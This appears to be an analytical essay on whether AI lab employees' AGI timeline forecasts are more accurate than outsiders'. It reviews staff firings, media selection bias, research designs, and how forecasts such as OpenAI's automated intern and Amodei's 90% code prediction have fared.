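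The researchers dispute this. Korbak reports being told, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting and then failed to act on a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

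Outsiders can't settle who is right while OpenAI keeps the details private, but the firings could make employees more careful either way. In the letter, three former employees who had a dispute with the company claim that its communications about the firings have made current staff "afraid to speak", and that such abrupt dismissals are "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff, but the claim is plausible because employees who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure they are following it.

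None of the published accusations concerns a timeline forecast. The most likely effect on discussion of timelines is that staff will share less about unreleased models, which are the main thing they know about that outsiders don't. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving METR and other outside evaluators less access, which would make it harder to check staff forecasts against what the models can do.

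OpenAI employees had complained about limits on speech before. In 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

Lab staff can sometimes criticize their employer openly, as events at Anthropic showed a month before the dismissals became public. Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Hubinger was one of two current employees who publicly agreed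 with Coxon. Two people out of thousands are weak evidence of how free the others feel to speak, particularly as a senior researcher is harder to replace than a new one.

### Whom the media quote

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Mills, Coxon claimed in them that AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Anthropic's survey of 1,334 employees is much better evidence about staff opinion, but it is very unlikely to have as many readers.

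Publishers probably prefer alarming predictions, as AI Impacts points out, and a prediction of rapid change within two years is more alarming than one of slow change over thirty. Nobody seems to have counted how often journalists quote lab staff with early and late timelines, so the size of this bias is unknown. Late forecasts can also make news when the speaker is famous and the view is unexpected, as when Karpathy said AGI was a decade away.

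The first case in the table above, with 30 early, 20 middle and 6 late speakers, shows what quoting could add. If journalists quote half of the early speakers, a quarter of the middle ones and a tenth of the late ones, they will quote 15, 5 and 0.6 people on average. Of those quoted, 73% will expect the milestone by 2028 and 3% will expect it after 2032, although these two groups are the same size at the lab.

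People who collect predictions can introduce a similar bias by accident. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. AI Impacts found that the collection it studied counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't give a date. The collection also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who had apparently chosen between three answers: within 70 years, much later and never. It left out the people who chose the other two. A list of statements by lab staff will have the same bias if it includes "automated researchers by 2028" but omits "not this decade".

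### Selection and private knowledge

Lab staff could have earlier timelines than outsiders because people who already expect AI soon are more likely to join labs, or because staff learn things there, such as how good the unreleased models are. Outsiders should bring their own forecasts forward if the difference comes from what staff have learned, but not if it comes only from who joined.

A one-time survey can't distinguish the two, but forecasts from the same people before and after they join a lab would help. The table gives two hypothetical results for recruits and similar people who work elsewhere.

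| | Recruits, before joining | Recruits, a year later | Similar people, at the start | Similar people, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early believers join | 2030 | 2029 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Working at the lab changes minds | 2034 | 2029 | 2035 | 2034 |

The final medians are five years apart in both rows. In the top row, the whole gap existed before the recruits started work, and both groups then moved by one year, perhaps because of progress that everyone could see. In the bottom row, one year of the gap existed beforehand, and the other four appeared while the recruits were at the lab.

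The questions would have to stay the same each time, because a change in wording could easily look like a change in opinion. Grace found that people gave later forecasts when asked how likely human-level AI was by a certain year than when asked for the year it would reach a certain probability. They gave it a 30% chance within 40 years when asked the first way and a 50% chance when asked the second.

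Even the bottom row wouldn't prove that the recruits had learned anything true, because they might have absorbed their colleagues' opinions. A lab could separate the two explanations when it gives employees access to a new model in stages. If it asked everyone for a forecast just before the second group got access, both groups would have heard the same company messaging, but only one would have used the model. A difference between their forecasts would be good evidence that direct experience matters, provided the lab chose the groups at random and the people with access hadn't told the others what they had seen.

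Another test is to compare how accurately staff and outsiders predict things that happen soon, such as how well the next models will do on a difficult benchmark. Staff should do better if they really know more, but not if they have only picked up the local mood.

Forecasts from people who leave the labs would be useful too. If someone's timeline was early because they knew about internal models, their forecast should drift towards those of similar outsiders as that knowledge goes out of date. If they already expected an early date before they joined, their forecast should stay early. People who resign over safety or out of disillusionment are a poor sample for this, so it would be better to follow people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city.

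Secret models can also explain only so much of the gap between staff and outside forecasts. If a lab's best model is six months ahead of anything public, outsiders will see something similar six months later, and should then move towards the forecasts that staff gave earlier. If the gap stays at five or ten years through several releases, secret models are probably not the main cause. Staff may still know things that outsiders can't learn from a release, such as how many promising ideas the lab hasn't had time to try.

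Nobody seems to have published before-and-after forecasts of this kind. LEAP could eventually produce some, but so few of its panelists work at the largest AI companies that it will record few job changes. Labs could ask applicants for their timelines, but applicants would have an incentive to say what they thought the lab wanted to hear.

A training program such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars might be a better place to start. An outside researcher could ask all new participants for their forecasts, repeat the questions every year, and compare those who later join frontier labs with those who don't. Since the program trains people for AI safety research, the results might not apply to an engineer who joined a lab for the pay.

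## How earlier forecasts by lab staff have turned out

If lab staff know more than outsiders, they should predict better. Only a few of their dated forecasts have come due, and most of those came from companies or executives rather than ordinary employees. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026, along with two forecasts from interview studies that have not yet come due.

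| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome so far | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will have an automated research intern | Oct 2025 | Sept 2026 | Met by OpenAI's definition, disputed | OpenAI |
| AI will write 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to Sept 2025 | True at Anthropic about a year late | Amodei, who said it came true on time |
| "Powerful AI" will emerge (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Undecided | Nobody yet |
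| Agents will code and run experiments from plain-language instructions (two of Owen's eight) | 2024 | 2029 | Already happening in part | Nobody |
| AI will complete 40-hour software tasks half the time (Participant 1) | Aug or Sept 2025 | Spring 2027 | Ahead of schedule in July 2026 | Nobody |

### The automated research intern

OpenAI's description of its goal changed before the deadline. In October 2025 Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. When OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the goal, it still included some tasks of that length, but it described the tasks as "well-defined" and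 the system as working "under human direction".

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition also doesn't specify a required success rate, so a system that finished a three-day task one time in ten could arguably qualify.

In OpenAI's data from the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Needing help isn't necessarily a failure, since human interns need it too.

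The agents then improved quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Neither row reaches "a few days", and agents did worse on the longer tasks.

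Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If 40% of delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to choose easy tasks 91% of the time, it rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Better delegation and better agents probably both contributed to the real change, because OpenAI also reports that researchers delegated more complex work during the year.

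The type of task also matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether the intern has arrived, depending on which of these tasks they mostly need help with.

Agents also appear to do some of the work of a helpful junior colleague. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

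OpenAI seems to have met the goal as it defined it in September, but not the more demanding goal of an autonomous intern. Even a clear success would be modest evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI could work towards the target and grade its own result.

### Ninety percent of code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

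In October 2025 Amodei said that the first prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Anthropic's later figures make this doubtful for the company as a whole. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cited Anthropic's figure of 80% for Claude's share of the company's code. Anthropic's registration filing puts the share at over 90% in September 2026. Amodei may have meant particular teams or measured code differently.

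The change took about 18 months by the company-wide figures, three to six times as long as Amodei predicted. Anthropic was also an unusually favorable place to test the claim, since its staff build the model and use it all day. Amodei hadn't limited the prediction to Anthropic, and 90% would have been much harder to reach across all code.

Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at a frontier lab, but wrong by about a year on the date. Someone who thought in March 2025 that this would take ten years was further off. An error of about a year would matter a lot for a forecast of automated researchers in 2028, but much less in an argument over whether they will arrive in 2028 or 2045.

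The fulfilled prediction also meant less for research than many people would have guessed. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, a month before its share of the code passed 90% in the filing. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure had been under 1% in February, so Claude's role in research was growing very quickly too.

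### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software interface a human worker uses, can work on a task by themselves for days or weeks, and can operate physical equipment through a digital connection.

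The forecast period is still under way. So far, AI has done best in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and another produced a large batch of new results in October. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, but many of the other results came with formal proofs.

AI looks less advanced at AI research itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's view that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers told METR about "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

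Anthropic's expectation may therefore turn out to be right about some disciplines and wrong about "most". Nobody has agreed to judge it, and people could argue for years about whether a system is as good as a Nobel Prize winner in a field where it hasn't yet made a discovery. It is also unclear how many employees shared the expectation, because Anthropic's 2026 staff poll was about 2030, not 2027.

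### Owen's interviewees after two years

The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 predicted what would happen by about 2029. With almost three years left, the two who expected agents to code and run experiments look closest to the truth. One of them thought agents might also manage training runs. OpenAI's researchers now delegate both kinds of work, though the agents often fail.

Six participants doubted that agents would soon handle well-defined experiments and debugging. They seem to have been too cautious about the experiments, but may have been more accurate about difficult low-level code, judging by OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code.

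One pessimist put the upper limit for the gain in productivity at 20 to 50%. The median respondent in METR's survey of technical workers has since reported a gain of 40 to 100% in the value of their work. If those self-reports are even roughly right, many people have already reached that limit.

All eight expected engineering to drive automation first, and this prediction has held up well. In OpenAI's data for January to August 2026, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. The Rundown AI reported that people at OpenAI credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so AI may be starting to contribute ideas too.

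None of this shows that lab staff forecast better than others. At most three of the eight worked at frontier labs, and the two optimists may not have been among them.

### Milestones and the 40-hour task

Field looked back in August 2026 at the milestones that the 25 interviewees had suggested watching for a year earlier. Field thinks AI has since passed several, and gives three examples:

- OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
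- The Japanese company Sakana built an "AI Scientist" whose papers passed peer review at workshops.
- Karpathy built a setup in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and repeats the process.

The first two are weaker examples than they seem. Both labs had announced gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025, and Sakana had announced its first peer-reviewed workshop paper that March. The interviews began in August, so AI had passed these milestones before anyone named them, unless Field has later and better results in mind.

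The participants named milestones that would persuade them AI was close to improving itself, but most didn't say when they expected those milestones, so their answers weren't forecasts. Somebody who named the Olympiad might have expected success within a month or within a decade. Field could test whether the participants treat these events as evidence by interviewing them again and checking whether those who named a milestone changed their minds after AI passed it.

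Participant 1, a current lab researcher, predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times, once every four months, to reach 40 hours in spring 2027. That implies a starting point of 1.25 hours and tasks of about 7 hours by early July 2026. At that time, 80,000 Hours reported that the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.

Progress was faster than Participant 1 expected, even though the forecast would have sounded aggressive to many academics. It may never be possible to check the forecast precisely, because METR has struggled to design tasks long enough to measure the best models, and a 40-hour result would require many tasks of about that length.

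### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on what lab staff say about current progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

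The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the evidence they can't see.

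Anthropic had already reported a significant speed-up from AI in August, but said publicly that it was still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It later wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case the company's public statement leaned towards understating the speed-up, whereas people who suspect hype would expect exaggeration.

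Some well-informed outsiders had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This is probably the clearest case of a lab's own estimates being more accurate than those of careful outsiders. However, Anthropic was estimating the present speed-up rather than forecasting a future one, and it had data that the outsiders didn't.

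Whether Anthropic was more accurate about AI's contribution depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80%, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the resulting progress comes from that computing power. In Greenblatt's model of research, doubling labor alone makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, while doubling both labor and computing power makes it twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out a contribution from computing power used for experiments.

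The comparison also changes if the index includes other companies' models, which lowers METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to 1.4. The table multiplies the extra speed by AI's share of the credit.

| Assumptions | Total speed-up | AI's share of the extra speed | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main figures | 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| Tadepalli's share | 1.9 times | Under 50% | Under 1.5 times |
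| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |

Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5 fits the first row, and the top of Greenblatt's range fits the last.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present). OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later, and coding agents had little to do with the jump. If so, staff were right that progress was speeding up but wrong about the reason, and their forecasts would be too early if they assumed that better agents would keep making progress faster.

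### Who changed their minds in 2026

Several prominent forecasts moved earlier during the year. Hassabis moved up his expected date for AGI, as described above. Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

In its account of this reversal, 80,000 Hours notes that there had been little visible progress on continual learning, which skeptics had named as a major obstacle. Agents became useful anyway, apparently because larger training runs made each step of a long task more reliable. This counts against one popular argument for late dates, because researchers who correctly identify an ability AI lacks can still be wrong that it needs that ability to do the job.

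Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, said in November 2025 that progress seemed slower than the scenario and that 2030 was a better guess. By the following spring he was giving earlier dates again. A year after Kokotajlo moved to 2030, Mowshowitz judged METR's findings to be several months ahead of AI 2027.

Clear examples from 2026 of lab staff moving their forecasts to later dates are hard to find. Among current staff, Clark came closest by describing a "somewhat bearish signal" from the two rejected AI papers, but didn't give a new probability. People whose forecasts moved by only a few months in either direction probably saw no reason to announce it.

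OpenAI's November report gives less direct evidence of researchers' views. In its survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This shows that they valued the agents highly, but it doesn't give a timeline. One interviewed researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last, while others complained about agents' poor judgment and "AI slop".

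Outsiders also updated their views. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shifted strongly towards expecting full automation earlier, because AI was already better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realized. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, also found the public evidence striking in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. We would expect these shifts if staff had useful private knowledge, but most of the published examples come from people who felt they had something to report.

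Large revisions aren't by themselves a sign of bad forecasting, since people should change their minds when they learn something surprising. But good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a lab's staff expect every new model to shorten their timelines, they should shorten them now.

### Counting the misses

People mostly hear about old forecasts when someone has a reason to bring them up. Suppose lab staff made 100 forecasts and 20 came true. If people retell half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the public will hear about 10 successes and 8 failures, and the staff will seem to have been right 56% of the time instead of 20%.

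Luck can also produce impressive individual records. If 500 employees each picked a year at random from 2026 to 2035, and the event happened in that decade, about 50 would pick the right year, and some of them would later get a reputation for foresight.

We also can't yet give people with late timelines credit for being right. In December 2026 we can see whether a prediction for 2026 came true. A prediction for 2040 can't come true for another 14 years, though it can fail sooner if the event happens first. Almost all the forecasts that have come true so far, or expired without the event happening, will therefore have early dates.

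A fair score would include every forecast a group made, with its probability and exact wording recorded at the time. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose six of ten milestones arrive on time. An enthusiast had given each a 90% chance, and a more cautious colleague had given each 60%.

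- The enthusiast scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33.
- The colleague scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24.
- Someone who answered 50% every time scores 0.25.

The enthusiast predicted all six events with more confidence than anyone else, but still did worse than a person who knew nothing.

Comparing staff forecasts with outsiders' would also require both groups to answer the same questions at the same time. Amodei's coding forecast was about a year too early, while LEAP's experts expected a programming score in 2030 that a model reached soon after the survey closed. These errors are in opposite directions but concern different events, so they don't show which group forecasts better.

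Anthropic's polls on drop-in replacements come closest to a complete record, because the company published the wrong answers as well as the right ones. In February and April 2026, 24 of the 34 answers were that the model wasn't a replacement for a junior researcher and probably wouldn't become one within three months. Anthropic later judged that even the newer Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, so those 24 answers (71%) were presumably right and the other 10 wrong, before any follow-up conversations. But anyone who answered "no" both times would have been right every time, and because Anthropic didn't ask for exact probabilities, we can't tell whether the people who gave the 10 wrong answers were confident or thought the chance was 51%.
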